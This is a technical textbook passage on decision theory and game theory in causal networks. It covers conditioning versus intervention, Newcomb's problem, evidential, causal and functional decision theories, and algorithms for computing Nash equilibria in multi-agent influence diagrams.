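The calculations so far have used the player's whole decision context. If a calculation leaves out part of that context, the player's action can be evidence about the missing part. Graduates in the hiring game do well partly because most of them are hard-working, so their results are a poor guide to how university would affect everyone. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people should ever treat their own choices as evidence in this way. Drawing the problem as a network helps show where they disagree.

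### Seeing an action and setting it

Suppose again that hard-working workers attend university with probability 0.9 and lazy ones with probability 0.2, and that the employer hires graduates only. A hard-working graduate then gets 4 and a lazy one gets −1. Someone who knows only that a worker attended should expect that worker's utility to be

$$\frac{0.27\times 4+0.14\times(-1)}{0.41}\approx 2.29.$$

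Now suppose a new law makes everybody attend, and the employer keeps hiring graduates. The share of hard-working people among graduates falls to their share in the population, and the worker's expected utility is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0.5.

The first calculation conditions on attendance. The second is an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(attends). An intervention on a node replaces its table or decision rule with one that always produces the chosen value. This removes the edges into the node and leaves all the other tables and rules as they were. With $t$ for the worker's type and $h$ for the hiring decision, the two distributions are

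$$P(t,h\mid\text{attends})=\frac{P(t)\,\sigma_W(\text{attends}\mid t)\,\sigma_E(h\mid\text{attends})}{P(\text{attends})},$$

$$P(t,h\mid do(\text{attends}))=P(t)\,\sigma_E(h\mid\text{attends}).$$

The worker's rule $\sigma_W$ appears only in the first. Attendance is evidence of being hard-working because of this rule, which the law overrides.

Interventions, unlike conditioning, require the network's arrows to run from causes to effects. We could reverse the arrow between Type and Attendance and adjust the tables to keep every probability the same, but an intervention on Attendance would then give 2.29 instead of 0.5, as if studying made people hard-working. A network whose arrows give the right answers for both interventions and observations is called a causal Bayesian network.

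### When the two calculations agree

Conditioning and intervening give the same answer once the player knows the values of all the decision's parents. Given the action $d$ and the whole context $\mathbf{pa}_D$, the player's own rule cancels, as it did in the calculation of conditional expected utilities, and leaves only $R(x)$, the product of all the other tables and rules. The intervention do($d$) removes the player's rule from the start, so it leaves the same product:

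$$P(x\mid d,\mathbf{pa}_D)= \frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'}R(x')}=P(x\mid do(d),\mathbf{pa}_D),$$

where the sum runs over all plays with the same action and context, and both have positive probability. Since the distributions are equal, so are the expected utilities.

A hard-working worker therefore expects 4 from attending, and a lazy one −1, whether they choose to attend or are required to by law. Both 2.29 and 0.5 are weighted averages of 4 and −1. A player who sees everything that influences their choice never has to decide which calculation to use. The decision is hard when something the player can't see influences both their choice and the outcome.

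### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known hard case around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. The player may take only the second box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the second box only if it forecast one-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time.

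If we draw the prediction as a child of the choice, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000. One-boxing is worth more as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Because the prediction came first, we could instead draw it as a node that does not descend from the choice. Let $q$ be the fixed probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing. One-boxing is then worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q+1{,}000$, so two-boxing is better by 1,000 for any $q$.

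### Wolpert and Benford: two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford (2013), in *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox*, argue that the two answers belong to different games. An earlier version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, sets out the argument through two characters, Fearful and Realist. With only two variables, the choice $y$ and the prediction $g$, one can factorise their joint distribution in two ways:

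$$P(y,g)=P(y)\,P(g\mid y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(y,g)=P(g)\,P(y\mid g).$$

Fearful uses the first. The player sets $P(y)$, the predictor sets $P(g\mid y)$, and Fearful takes one box. Realist uses the second and adds that players who can't see the prediction must choose the same way whatever it is, so $P(y\mid g)$ equals some distribution $h(y)$. The player sets $h$, the predictor sets $P(g)$, and Realist takes both boxes.

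Trying to combine the two games leads to a contradiction. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$ whichever choice the player makes, as Fearful assumes, and that the player one-boxes with probability $z$ independently of the prediction, as Realist assumes. The odds of one-boxing must then be the same after either prediction:

$$\frac{\alpha z}{(1-\alpha)(1-z)}=\frac{(1-\alpha)z}{\alpha(1-z)}.$$

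If $z$ is strictly between 0 and 1, this requires $\alpha^2=(1-\alpha)^2$, so $\alpha$ must be one half. If the predictor is more accurate than that, the player can't randomise independently of the prediction. A player who doesn't randomise avoids this contradiction, but still violates Realist's assumption that the player has no influence on the probability of a one-boxing forecast. With a 90% accurate predictor, that probability is 0.9 if the player always one-boxes and 0.1 if the player always two-boxes.

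Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is not properly posed, and that specifying the network gives it a single correct answer. They call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant because the contradiction arises at any accuracy above one half. The accuracy still affects what Fearful should do. At 50.03%, the games remain incompatible, but taking both boxes is the better choice in each.

The argument doesn't depend on the order of events either. The predictor could make its "prediction" after the choice, perhaps by watching the player. Fearful would then assume that the predictor sees the choice fairly reliably, and Realist would assume that the player can hide it completely. *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, a later paper in *Synthese*, agrees that Newcomb's story lacks the causal information needed to settle its probabilities, and offers a correction to Wolpert and Benford's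 formal proof.

### Replies from the two sides

The argument depends on there being only two variables. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws Newcomb's problem with a third, the player's predisposition to take one box or two. The predisposition influences both the choice and the prediction, and no arrow joins those two.

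Suppose that half of all people are predisposed to one-box and half to two-box, that people act on their predisposition, and that the predictor detects it correctly 90% of the time. Conditioning on the choice gives Fearful's figures of 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. Intervening on the choice doesn't change the probability of either predisposition, so the probability of a one-boxing forecast stays at 0.5. One-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. Both answers come from the same network, so the two sides can agree about the facts and still disagree about which calculation a chooser should use.

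Evidential decision theorists condition on the choice because it is good evidence about the prediction, even if it doesn't cause it. They also note that people who take only one box leave with a million far more often than people who take both. Causal decision theorists treat the choice as an intervention, because it can't alter what is already in the box. They can answer the charge of inconsistency by pointing out that the predictor's 90% record describes people who act on their predispositions. If something outside the system set the choice instead, the predictor would be right only half the time in this example, which is consistent with the network.

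The agreement result from the hiring game applies here too. Suppose people occasionally act against their predisposition, and a player knows they are inclined to take one box. The predictor then has a 0.9 probability of forecasting one-boxing whatever the player does, so the expected payoff is 900,000 for one-boxing and 901,000 for two-boxing, even when calculated by conditioning on the choice. Evidential decision theorists therefore have a reason to take one box only if they are unsure of their own predisposition, or if the predictor can detect something else about how they will choose.

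This reply doesn't refute Wolpert and Benford's point that the story must specify what the player controls. The game is Realist's if the player controls the choice directly, without affecting the predisposition, and Fearful's if the player controls the predisposition. Mechanised graphs have a standard place for a predisposition, which ordinary networks lack.

### Mechanised graphs

A mechanised graph adds a new parent to every node of a network. The new parent of a decision node $D$ is a decision-rule node, $\Pi_D$, whose value is the whole rule the player uses at $D$. The new parent of a chance or utility node $V$ is a parameter node, $\Theta_V$, whose value is the table at $V$. Hammond and colleagues call the new nodes "mechanism variables" and the original ones "object-level variables".

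Edges into a rule node come from the mechanisms that the player considers when choosing the rule. The MAID for the hiring game has five nodes, so its mechanised graph has ten. If each player's rule must be best in every context, the worker's rule depends on the worker's utility table and the employer's rule. The employer's rule depends on the employer's utility table, the table for Type and the worker's rule. The two rule nodes therefore point at each other. Such cycles are normal among mechanisms, although the original network must be acyclic.

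To model how players choose, Hammond and colleagues attach a "rationality relation" to each rule node. It lists the acceptable rules for every combination of values of the node's parents. They use a relation rather than a function because several rules may be equally good. A strategy profile that satisfies all the relations is a rational outcome. If the relations require best responses and each player makes one decision, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. A question about the game can therefore have several answers, one for each equilibrium.

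The earlier calculations didn't need the do notation because they took the decision context and all the rules as given, which covers every parent of a decision in the mechanised graph. In Newcomb's problem, however, the players are unsure of their own rule. The graph can also represent players who can't tell two of their decisions apart. Fox and colleagues give these players a single rule node with edges to both decisions.

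### Causal games

A causal game is a MAID in which every strategy profile induces a causal Bayesian network, so its arrows are causal whatever rules the players adopt. Because the game has players, an intervention also raises the question of whether they know about it when they choose their rules.

The law that made everybody attend university left the employer's rule unchanged, which is reasonable if the employer hasn't heard about the law. Hammond and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention, and it acts on the object-level node Attendance. If the employer knows about the law, the intervention is pre-policy. It then acts on the worker's rule node and can also change the employer's rule. A graduate is now hard-working with probability only 0.3, so the employer rejects everybody. All workers lose utility by studying and none gets a job, so the worker's expected utility is 0.3 × (−1)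 + 0.7 × (−6) = −4.5.

The following table gives the worker's expected utility starting from each of the hiring game's two equilibria.

| What happens | Only hard-working workers attend, and the employer hires graduates | Nobody attends, and the employer rejects everybody |
|---|---|---|
| We observe that the worker attended | 4 | Undefined |
| The law makes everybody attend, and the employer doesn't know | 0.5 | −4.5 |
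| The law makes everybody attend, and the employer knows | −4.5 | −4.5 |

Hammond and colleagues' version has equal numbers of hard-working and lazy workers, a study cost of only 2 for lazy workers, and a penalty of 1 for rejecting a hard-working one. Given that a worker attended, their expected utility is 3.5 or 4, depending on the equilibrium. For a worker forced to attend without the firm's knowledge, the paper lists −1.5 and 3.5. Values between these are also possible, because in the equilibrium where nobody attends, the firm may hire graduates with any probability $q$, and the forced worker expects $5q-1.5$.

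They also consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows this. A degree then gives the firm no information about the worker, the firm does best by hiring everybody, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. With the numbers in the hiring game here, the employer would reject everybody under the same lottery, and the worker's expected payoff would be −2.25.

With one decision-maker who forgets nothing relevant, changing a rule directly has much the same effect as changing the rule node, and earlier work on influence diagrams treated the two alike. With several players the difference can be large, as the table shows. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to interventions that only some players know about. If two employers were recruiting and only one had heard of the law, that one would stop hiring graduates and the other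 would keep hiring them. The paper also proves that any causal intervention can be broken down into a set of "primitive" ones.

Causal games can also answer counterfactual questions, which combine observing with intervening. One such question is what workers who avoided university would have got by attending. Under the earlier rule with attendance probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, only about 5% of these workers are hard-working. Setting their attendance while keeping that proportion gives an expected utility of about −0.75. The workers who did attend have an expected utility of 2.29. Weighting these figures by the shares of workers who avoided university (0.59) and attended (0.41) gives 0.5, the expected utility of making everybody attend.

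Counterfactuals are harder when players randomise. A decision rule gives the probability of each action in each context, but it doesn't determine how a player's random choice in one context relates to the choice they would have made in another. Hammond and colleagues assume that players randomise separately for every context and every rule. Their "structural" causal games represent this randomness with extra chance variables. A different assumption could change the answers to counterfactual questions.

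### Telling decision theories apart

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised graphs to define decision theories by which node each theory conditions or intervenes on. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, the player's rule influences both the choice and the table that governs the prediction. Evidential decision theory conditions on the choice, which is evidence about the rule and so about the prediction. Causal decision theory intervenes on the choice, which removes the rule's influence on it, so the prediction doesn't change.

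Under a third approach, functional decision theory, players should choose the behavior they want from every instance of their decision procedure. MacDermott and colleagues represent this as an intervention on the player's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, this intervention changes both the choice and the prediction, so the player takes one box.

Evidential and functional decision theory recommend different choices when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor fills the second box only if it forecasts that the player would take that box alone on seeing it full. Players who see the million already know the forecast, so their choice gives them no further evidence about it. Evidential and causal decision theorists therefore take both boxes. Functional decision theorists evaluate the whole rule for choosing, as if they had not yet looked. With a 90% accurate predictor, the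 rule "take one box if it is full, otherwise both" is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 900,100, while always taking both is worth 101,000. A player who could make a binding promise in advance would promise to follow the first rule.

MacDermott and colleagues call a decision theory "updateless" if it evaluates a rule without conditioning on what the player has observed. Evidential and causal decision theory both have updateless versions, and a player who follows either one takes one box in the transparent problem.

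A prisoner's dilemma between two players who run identical source code shows how causal and functional decision theory differ. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If an intervention physically changes one player's rule, the other's rule stays the same, and defection is best. Functional decision theory uses a "logical" notion of causation, in which the intervention changes what the shared program does. Both rules then change together, and cooperation is best. The standard definition of Nash equilibrium holds the other player's strategy fixed, so it is closer to the physical notion.

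| Theory | What it evaluates | Newcomb | Transparent version | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $E[U\mid D,\text{observations}]$ | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Causal | $E[U\mid do(D),\text{observations}]$ | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateless evidential | $E[U\mid \Pi_D]$ | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | $E[U\mid do(\Pi_D)]$, physical causation | One box | One box | Defect |
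| Functional | $E[U\mid do(\Pi_D)]$, logical causation | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Functional, with updating | $E[U\mid do(D),\text{observations}]$, logical causation | One box | Both | Cooperate |

The definitions are precise, but applying functional theory requires information that nobody knows how to collect. An experimenter can estimate the effect of an action by assigning it at random, but there is no comparable way to find out what would follow if a program computed something different. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the updateless evidential theory may be an adequate substitute, since it needs no causal model and seems to differ from functional theory only in problems that may not be well defined.

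Causal decision theory also depends on how one draws the graph. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein likewise formalise it as an intervention on the action node, but they doubt that this always identifies the best action, because someone must first draw a graph in which the action is a separate node.

The graphs can also expose badly stated problems. Suppose the predictor in the transparent version tried to forecast the choice itself. A player could decide to take one box only if it was empty, and every forecast would then be wrong. The graph would have one arrow from the choice to the prediction and another from the prediction to the choice. Letting the prediction depend on the rule avoids this cycle, because the rule specifies what the player would do in each case.

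### Which theory does better?

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) asks which decision theory a policy-maker should teach to make people as well off as possible on average. Sjölander's network for Newcomb's problem has a node for the player's decision theory, with arrows to both the choice and the prediction. As in MacDermott and colleagues' graph, no arrow runs from the choice to the prediction.

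Suppose players have accurate beliefs and the predictor is reliable enough for evidential decision theorists to take one box. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which teaching people causal instead of evidential theory raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. People taught causal theory gain 1,000 from the extra box and lose an average of $1{,}000{,}000\,\Delta$ from the other box, so causal theory does better only if $\Delta$ is below 0.001. If the predictor forecasts correctly 90% of the time whichever theory people learn, $\Delta$ is 0.8, and evidential theory does better by an average of 799,000. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, and the teaching changes none of these, $\Delta$ is zero and causal theory does better by 1,000.

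Sjölander's test compares ways of reasoning that people adopt before the prediction. A causal decision theorist could accept the result, support teaching evidential decision theory in schools, and still take both boxes once the prediction has been made.

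## Computing Nash equilibria by splitting the network

In many games, an analyst doesn't have to find all the rules in a Nash equilibrium at once, even though they are best responses to one another. If the best rule at one decision doesn't depend on the rules at the others, the analyst can find that rule first, turn the decision into a chance node, and continue with a smaller game. Koller and Milch showed how to find such decisions from the graph alone, and how to proceed when some decisions depend on each other.

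### Strategic relevance

Decision A strategically relies on decision B if the best rule at A can depend on the rule at B. B is then strategically relevant to A. Koller and Milch make this precise by comparing two strategy profiles that differ only at B. If some rule at A is optimal under the first profile but not the second, A relies on B.

In the hiring game, whether the employer should hire graduates depends on how often lazy workers attend university. Hiring therefore relies on Attendance, even though the employer sees whether each applicant attended. Attendance also relies on Hiring, because a degree is worth its cost only if it improves the chance of a job.

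The definition needs a correction for contexts that never arise. Hammond and colleagues describe two autonomous taxis that stop in turn outside one of two neighbouring hotels. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped, so it can pick the better hotel without knowing the first taxi's rule. But suppose the first taxi always stops at the expensive hotel. The second taxi's rule can then be optimal even if it would choose badly after seeing the first taxi at the cheap hotel, because that context never arises. If the first taxi switches to the cheap hotel, the same rule is no longer optimal, so by the definition above the second taxi would rely on the first.

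The later version of Koller and Milch's paper adds a condition to exclude such cases, and Hammond and colleagues adopt it. A relies on B only if the rule at A can't be made optimal again by changing it just in contexts that have probability zero under the first profile. Hammond and colleagues' formula refers to the second profile instead, which would make the condition empty, since changing a rule in contexts that play never reaches can't improve its expected utility.

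### Testing for relevance on the graph

Comparing strategy profiles one pair at a time would take far too long. Koller and Milch's test, which they call s-reachability, uses only the graph. It applies the imaginary-parent test for probability tables to another decision's rule:

1. Give B a new "dummy" parent, whose values stand for different possible rules at B.
2. Find the utility nodes that belong to A's owner and are descendants of A. The decision can't influence any others.
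3. Treat A and all its parents as known.
4. Check whether an open path leads from the dummy parent to any of those utility nodes. If so, B is s-reachable from A.

In symbols, with $\hat B$ for the dummy parent and $\mathcal{U}_A$ for the utility nodes found in step 2, B is s-reachable from A if

$$\hat B\;\not\perp\;\mathcal{U}_A\;\mid\;\{A\}\cup\mathbf{Pa}_A,$$

where $\not\perp$ means that the known variables do not d-separate the two sides.

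For the employer, the test finds the path already described, from the dummy parent through the known collider Attendance to Type and then to the employer's utility. For the worker, it finds a path from the dummy parent through Hiring to the worker's utility. This path is unblocked because the worker does not know the hiring decision when choosing.

Unlike d-separation, s-reachability can hold in only one direction. Koller and Milch illustrate this with five small two-player games. In the versions below, each player cares about both moves unless stated otherwise.

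| Game | First relies on second? | Second relies on first? |
|---|---|---|
| The second player sees the first's move, and nothing is hidden | Yes | No |
| The second sees only a chance result of the first's move, but cares about the move only through that result | Yes | No |
| Both move at once | Yes | Yes |
| Both move at once, and the first doesn't care what the second does | No | Yes |
| The first sees a card and bets; the second sees the bet but not the card, and the card affects both payoffs | Yes | Yes |

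The card game has the same structure as the hiring game. A player who sees a bet still has to know how the other player bets with good and bad cards.

The test is sound: if B is not s-reachable from A, then A does not rely on B, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. It is also complete, in that if B is s-reachable from A, then A relies on B in at least one game with the same graph, though not necessarily the one under study. If a lazy worker brought the employer a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 2, the employer would do best to hire everybody and could ignore the worker's rule, but the graph and the test result would be the same. The analyst would then solve together two decisions that could be solved separately, which takes more computing time but does not lead to a wrong equilibrium.

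The results of the test form a relevance graph, whose nodes are the game's decisions. Running the Bayes-Ball algorithm once per decision builds the whole graph in time at most quadratic in the size of the network.

Papers differ on which way the arrows point. Here, as in Koller and Milch's first paper, an arrow runs from a decision to the decisions it relies on. Hammond and colleagues use the same direction but note that Koller and Milch reversed it in their later work. The arrows in Fox and colleagues' mechanised graphs also point the opposite way, from a relevant rule to the rule that relies on it.

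### The order of solution in the story of the neighbours

In Koller and Milch's example, Alice may poison Bob's tree, Bob may call a tree doctor if the tree looks sick, and Alice then decides whether to build a patio. The analyst must work out which of the three decisions to solve first.

Bob's decision relies on neither of Alice's, because he sees whether the tree is sick and the patio doesn't affect him.

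Alice's patio decision relies on Bob's rule for calling a doctor, because she knows whether a doctor came but not whether the tree is sick. She can infer from a visit that the tree is sick if Bob calls a doctor only when it is, but she can infer nothing if he calls one every autumn as a precaution. In the graph, the doctor's visit is a collider between the dummy parent and the tree's sickness, and Alice knows its value. The patio decision does not rely on her rule for poisoning the tree, because she remembers whether she poisoned it.

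When Alice decides whether to poison the tree, she has to predict both later decisions, because Bob's response affects whether the tree dies and a clear view is worth more to her if she will have a patio.

The relevance graph therefore has arrows from the poison to the patio and the doctor, and from the patio to the doctor. It has no cycle, so an analyst can solve the decisions one at a time, first the doctor, then the patio, then the poison. Solving backwards is standard in games of perfect information, where every player sees everything that has happened. Neither Alice nor Bob has perfect information, but each knows enough for the method to work.

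### Solving the network in pieces

If the relevance graph has cycles, some decisions have to be solved together. Koller and Milch group them into strongly connected components. Two decisions belong to the same component if one can follow arrows from the first to the second and back again. A decision that isn't on any cycle forms a component by itself. The arrows between components never form a cycle, since any components on such a cycle would count as one. This makes it possible to put the components in order:

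1. Build the relevance graph and find its largest strongly connected components.
2. Give every decision an arbitrary fully mixed rule.
3. Choose an unsolved component that relies on no other unsolved component.
4. Treat every decision outside it as a chance node that follows its current rule.
5. Find a Nash equilibrium among the decisions in the component, and replace their current rules with the equilibrium rules.
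6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until every component has been solved.

For a component with one decision, step 5 only requires computing the conditional expected utilities and choosing the best action in each context. For a larger component, Koller and Milch convert the smaller game into a tree and pass it to a standard solver.

The simple case arises in a variant of the hiring game where the employer can see the worker's type. Knowing Type blocks the path through Attendance, so Hiring no longer relies on Attendance. The analyst first solves Hiring, where the best rule is to hire only the hard-working applicants and all of them, and then turns it into a chance node. A hard-working worker now gets 4 from attending university and 5 from not attending, while a lazy one gets −6 from attending and 0 from not attending, so nobody attends. The analyst solves two problems with one decision-maker each, without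 having to search for a pair of rules that are best responses to each other.

### Why the pieces fit together

The first component relies on nothing outside itself, so its rules remain in equilibrium whatever the algorithm does later. Each later component relies at most on itself and earlier components, whose rules no longer change. Changing the rules of several decisions at once can't affect a decision that relies on none of them individually, because one can make the changes one at a time. So when the algorithm finishes, no player can gain by changing rules within a single component.

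A player with decisions in several components also cannot gain by changing rules in more than one of them. If a player does change several, we can restore the original rules one component at a time, in the order the algorithm solved them. No step lowers the player's expected utility, because the original rules in each component were optimal and do not rely on any component solved later. The last step brings back the whole original strategy, so the changed strategy was no better.

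The argument assumes perfect recall, meaning that players remember their earlier decisions and everything they knew when making them. The relevance test covers one decision at a time, so the proof also has to rule out gains from changing several of a player's decisions within a component. With perfect recall, a player's later decision never relies on an earlier one, and one can restore the player's rules in turn, from the last decision to the first.

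This can fail without perfect recall. In the game of choosing left or right twice, a player who has forgotten the first choice may keep choosing left at both decisions, because the payoff rises only if both decision rules change at once.

### The road experiment

Koller and Milch tested the algorithm on a game about $n$ landowners with plots on both sides of a road. The road is built from north to south, and when it reaches a pair of plots, their owners choose what to build. Each owner has private information about what their plot is suitable for, and sees the buildings on the two plots immediately to the north. An owner's utility depends on this private information, their own building, and the buildings to the north, to the south and across the road.

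With three values for every variable, the game tree has $3^{2n}$ leaves, which is 6,561 for four plots. Many standard algorithms first convert the tree into strategic form, a table with an entry for every combination of the players' complete plans. An owner who sees three variables has 27 contexts, so $3^{27}$ plans. The two northernmost owners see only their own private information and have $3^3$ plans each. The table for four plots is too large for any computer to store. Koller and Milch put it at about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries, although their formula gives $3^{60}$, or about 4.2 × 10²⁸.

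Their algorithm solved the game for 34 plots in about 1 hour and 21 minutes, using the solver Gambit for the individual components. The tree for this game has $3^{68}$ leaves, about 2.8 × 10³², so even an algorithm that avoided the strategic form would have failed if it needed the whole tree.

The road game is easy to solve because its components contain only two decisions each, however long the road is. Owners rely on the decision across the road, which they can't see, and on the one immediately to the south, which comes later. They don't rely on the decision to the north, because they can see the building there and its owner's private information doesn't affect them. The algorithm therefore starts with the southernmost pair and works north. The tree for each pair needs only the two decisions, the owners' private information and the two buildings to the north. With these six variables it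 has 729 leaves, or 81 for the northernmost pair, which has no buildings to its north. The algorithm solves a game with 34 plots as 17 small games, and Koller and Milch found that the running time grew polynomially with the number of plots.

### Removing observations that don't matter

The experiment also depends on owners seeing only the nearest plots to the north. If they could see every building to the north, an owner in row $k$ would have $3^{2k-1}$ contexts, or more than 5 × 10¹⁵ in row 17. Splitting the game into pairs would not help much, because even one owner's rule would be too large to write down.

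Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, a report written in 2002, look for information edges that an analyst can delete before solving the game. They call a deletion safe if every Nash equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original. A set $X$ of a decision $D$'s parents is ignorable if

$$X\;\perp\;\mathcal{U}_D\;\mid\;\big(\mathbf{Pa}_D\cup\{D\}\big)\setminus X,$$

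so that once the player knows the other parents and the action, $X$ gives no further information about the utilities that the decision can influence.

An existing method for influence diagrams with one decision-maker deletes ignorable edges until none are left. Milch and Koller prove that this is also safe with several players, but it can miss edges that could be deleted. In one of their examples, a film star wants to avoid a robot fan, and the robot wants to find the star. Each chooses between two restaurants after seeing which has the prettier sign. Neither cares about the sign, but neither can safely ignore it while the other might use it to choose. Because the method considers one edge at a time, it deletes neither player's edge from the sign, although deleting both together is safe.

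Their new algorithm works in the opposite direction. It deletes all the information edges and then restores only those that would be useful to a player in the reduced game. It repeats this until nothing changes. In the film star example, it restores neither edge. In the road game where owners see everything to the north, it keeps each owner's private information and the edges from the row immediately to the north. Each owner then has at most 27 contexts, as in the game that Koller and Milch had already solved.

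A safe deletion creates no false equilibria, but it can lose real ones. In another example, the star wants the restaurant with the better food and no longer minds the robot. The robot knows which restaurant that is but cares only about eating with the star, who sees where the robot goes before choosing. In one equilibrium, the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows. Because the robot doesn't care about the food, the algorithm deletes the robot's information about it, and then the star's information about the robot's choice. If each restaurant is equally likely to be better, the star now gets the better food only half the time. Milch and Koller show that a lost equilibrium can be the one every player prefers.

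The hiring game shows that deleting an edge can be safe and still lose equilibria. Without the edge from Attendance to Hiring, the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which the employer rejects everybody. That is also an equilibrium of the original game, so deleting the edge is safe for these particular numbers, but the equilibrium in which hard-working workers get jobs can no longer be found. Milch and Koller's algorithms would keep this edge, because they delete edges only when doing so is safe for all possible probabilities and utilities.

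### Solving the hiring game

Attendance and Hiring rely on each other, so they form a single component and the algorithm can't split the hiring game. The worker and the employer each have only four deterministic strategies, so the game is small enough to solve by listing them. Each cell below gives the worker's expected utility, then the employer's.

| Who attends | Hire everybody | Hire only graduates | Hire only non-graduates | Reject everybody |
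|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only hard-working workers | 4.7, −0.5 | 1.2, 0.9 | 3.2, −1.4 | −0.3, 0 |
| Only lazy workers | 0.8, −0.5 | −0.7, −1.4 | −2.7, 0.9 | −4.2, 0 |
| Everybody | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | −4.5, 0 | −4.5, 0 |
| Nobody | 5, −0.5 | 0, 0 | 5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

In an equilibrium, the worker's number must be the highest in its column and the employer's the highest in its row, allowing for ties. Only two cells qualify: the one where only hard-working workers attend and the employer hires only graduates, and the one where nobody attends and the employer hires nobody. The cell where nobody attends and the employer would hire only graduates is not an equilibrium, because a hard-working worker could gain by attending.

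Allowing the players to randomise adds no new outcomes. Lazy workers never attend, because avoiding university is better for them whatever the employer does. If hard-working workers attend with any positive probability, all graduates are hard-working and the employer hires them. At most 30% of non-graduates are then hard-working, below the 40% needed to make hiring them worthwhile, so the employer rejects them. Given these hiring rules, hard-working workers always attend, which is the first equilibrium.

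If hard-working workers never attend, the employer still rejects non-graduates but never meets a graduate. The employer can then plan to hire graduates with any probability up to 0.2, because a hard-working worker would expect at most 5 × 0.2 − 1 = 0 from attending. These equilibria differ only in what the employer would do if a graduate appeared, and choosing between them requires a stricter definition of equilibrium.

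### Large components

Listing strategies is impractical for a large component, and converting it into a tree may be too. Koller and Milch left open whether one could use the structure inside a component. Blum and colleagues showed how to do so with a continuation method, which they adapted from one that the economists Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson had developed for ordinary games. The method starts from an altered game with an obvious solution, then gradually removes the alteration while tracking the solution.

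The alteration adds bonuses for certain actions, large enough to make each player's best strategy obvious. In the hiring game, a large bonus for hiring graduates would lead the employer to hire them, so hard-working workers would attend. This remains an equilibrium as the bonus shrinks to zero. A bonus for rejecting graduates would instead lead to the equilibrium where nobody attends, so the starting point can determine which equilibrium the method finds.

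Let $b$ be the list of bonuses and $\lambda$ the fraction of them still in force, so that $\lambda=1$ is the starting game and $\lambda=0$ is the original. Let $V(\sigma)$ list what each player would get from each deterministic course of action if the others followed the profile $\sigma$. Finally, let $R$ be a function that replaces any list of numbers with the nearest valid strategy profile. An equilibrium of the altered game satisfies

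$$\sigma=R\big(\sigma+V(\sigma)+\lambda b\big).$$

At an equilibrium, $R$ returns the profile it is given. If some action had a higher payoff than the ones a player was using, adding the payoffs would shift weight towards that action, and $R$ would return a different profile.

To follow the solution, write $w$ for the sum inside the brackets and define $F(w,\lambda)=w-R(w)-V(R(w))-\lambda b$, which is zero at every equilibrium. Small changes in $w$ and $\lambda$ must keep it at zero, so they satisfy

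$$\nabla_wF\;dw=-\nabla_\lambda F\;d\lambda.$$

The algorithm solves this equation for a direction, takes a step and repeats. The path can double back, with $\lambda$ rising for a while before it falls again. It can also cross $\lambda=0$ several times, and each crossing gives another equilibrium.

Calculating how each player's payoffs respond to changes in the other players' strategies takes up most of each step. In a game tree, this means summing over all the leaves. In a network, the calculation for each utility node depends only on the joint distribution of that node and two players' decisions and observations, which Bayesian network inference can provide. The full calculation takes time proportional to at most $\ell^2d^3+uNd^4$, where $\ell$ is the number of groups of variables that the inference algorithm uses, $d$ is the size of the largest group's table, $u$ is the number of utility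 nodes and $N$ is the number of players. When the tables are small, this time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

Blum and colleagues tested the method on games whose decisions all belong to one component, so splitting could not help. In one, a two-stage version of the road game, landowners first make a plan, then get an unreliable report of a neighbour's plan, and finally build, with a penalty for departing from their own plan. The network method solved the nine-landowner version, whose game tree has about 67 million leaves. Gambit and a tree-based version of the same continuation method needed too much time and memory for games of this size. The network method also solved games with up to 21 players in a chain, where each player shares payoffs only with their neighbours.

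No one has found a limit on how many steps the method may take. Rounding errors can also push it off the path, and one of the corrections that Blum and colleagues use removes the theoretical guarantee that it will reach an equilibrium. The method sometimes cycled and had to restart with new bonuses. Only two of the chain games needed this, but two-stage road games with eight owners needed an average of 1.2 restarts. The method also requires every course of action to have a probability of at least 0.0001, so it finds equilibria of a slightly altered game. Blum and colleagues recommend using Koller and Milch's algorithm to split a game into components first, then applying their method.

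### How hard the problem is in general

No known algorithm is fast for every network. Any strategic-form game can be written as a network with one decision per player, so finding an equilibrium in a network is at least as hard as finding one in a strategic-form game. Fox and colleagues conclude that the problem is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding it.

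Checking a proposed equilibrium can be hard too. One player's better strategy is enough to show that a profile is not an equilibrium, but showing that it is one requires ruling out a better strategy for every player. Fox and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete for networks of bounded treewidth (coNP contains the problems for which a "no" answer is easy to verify). Without that bound, even comparing two strategies requires difficult inference, and the problem is complete for the larger class coNP^PP, where verifying a "no" may take repeated use of a procedure that solves PP problems. Deciding whether a player can earn more than a given amount against fixed opponents is NP^PP-complete in general.

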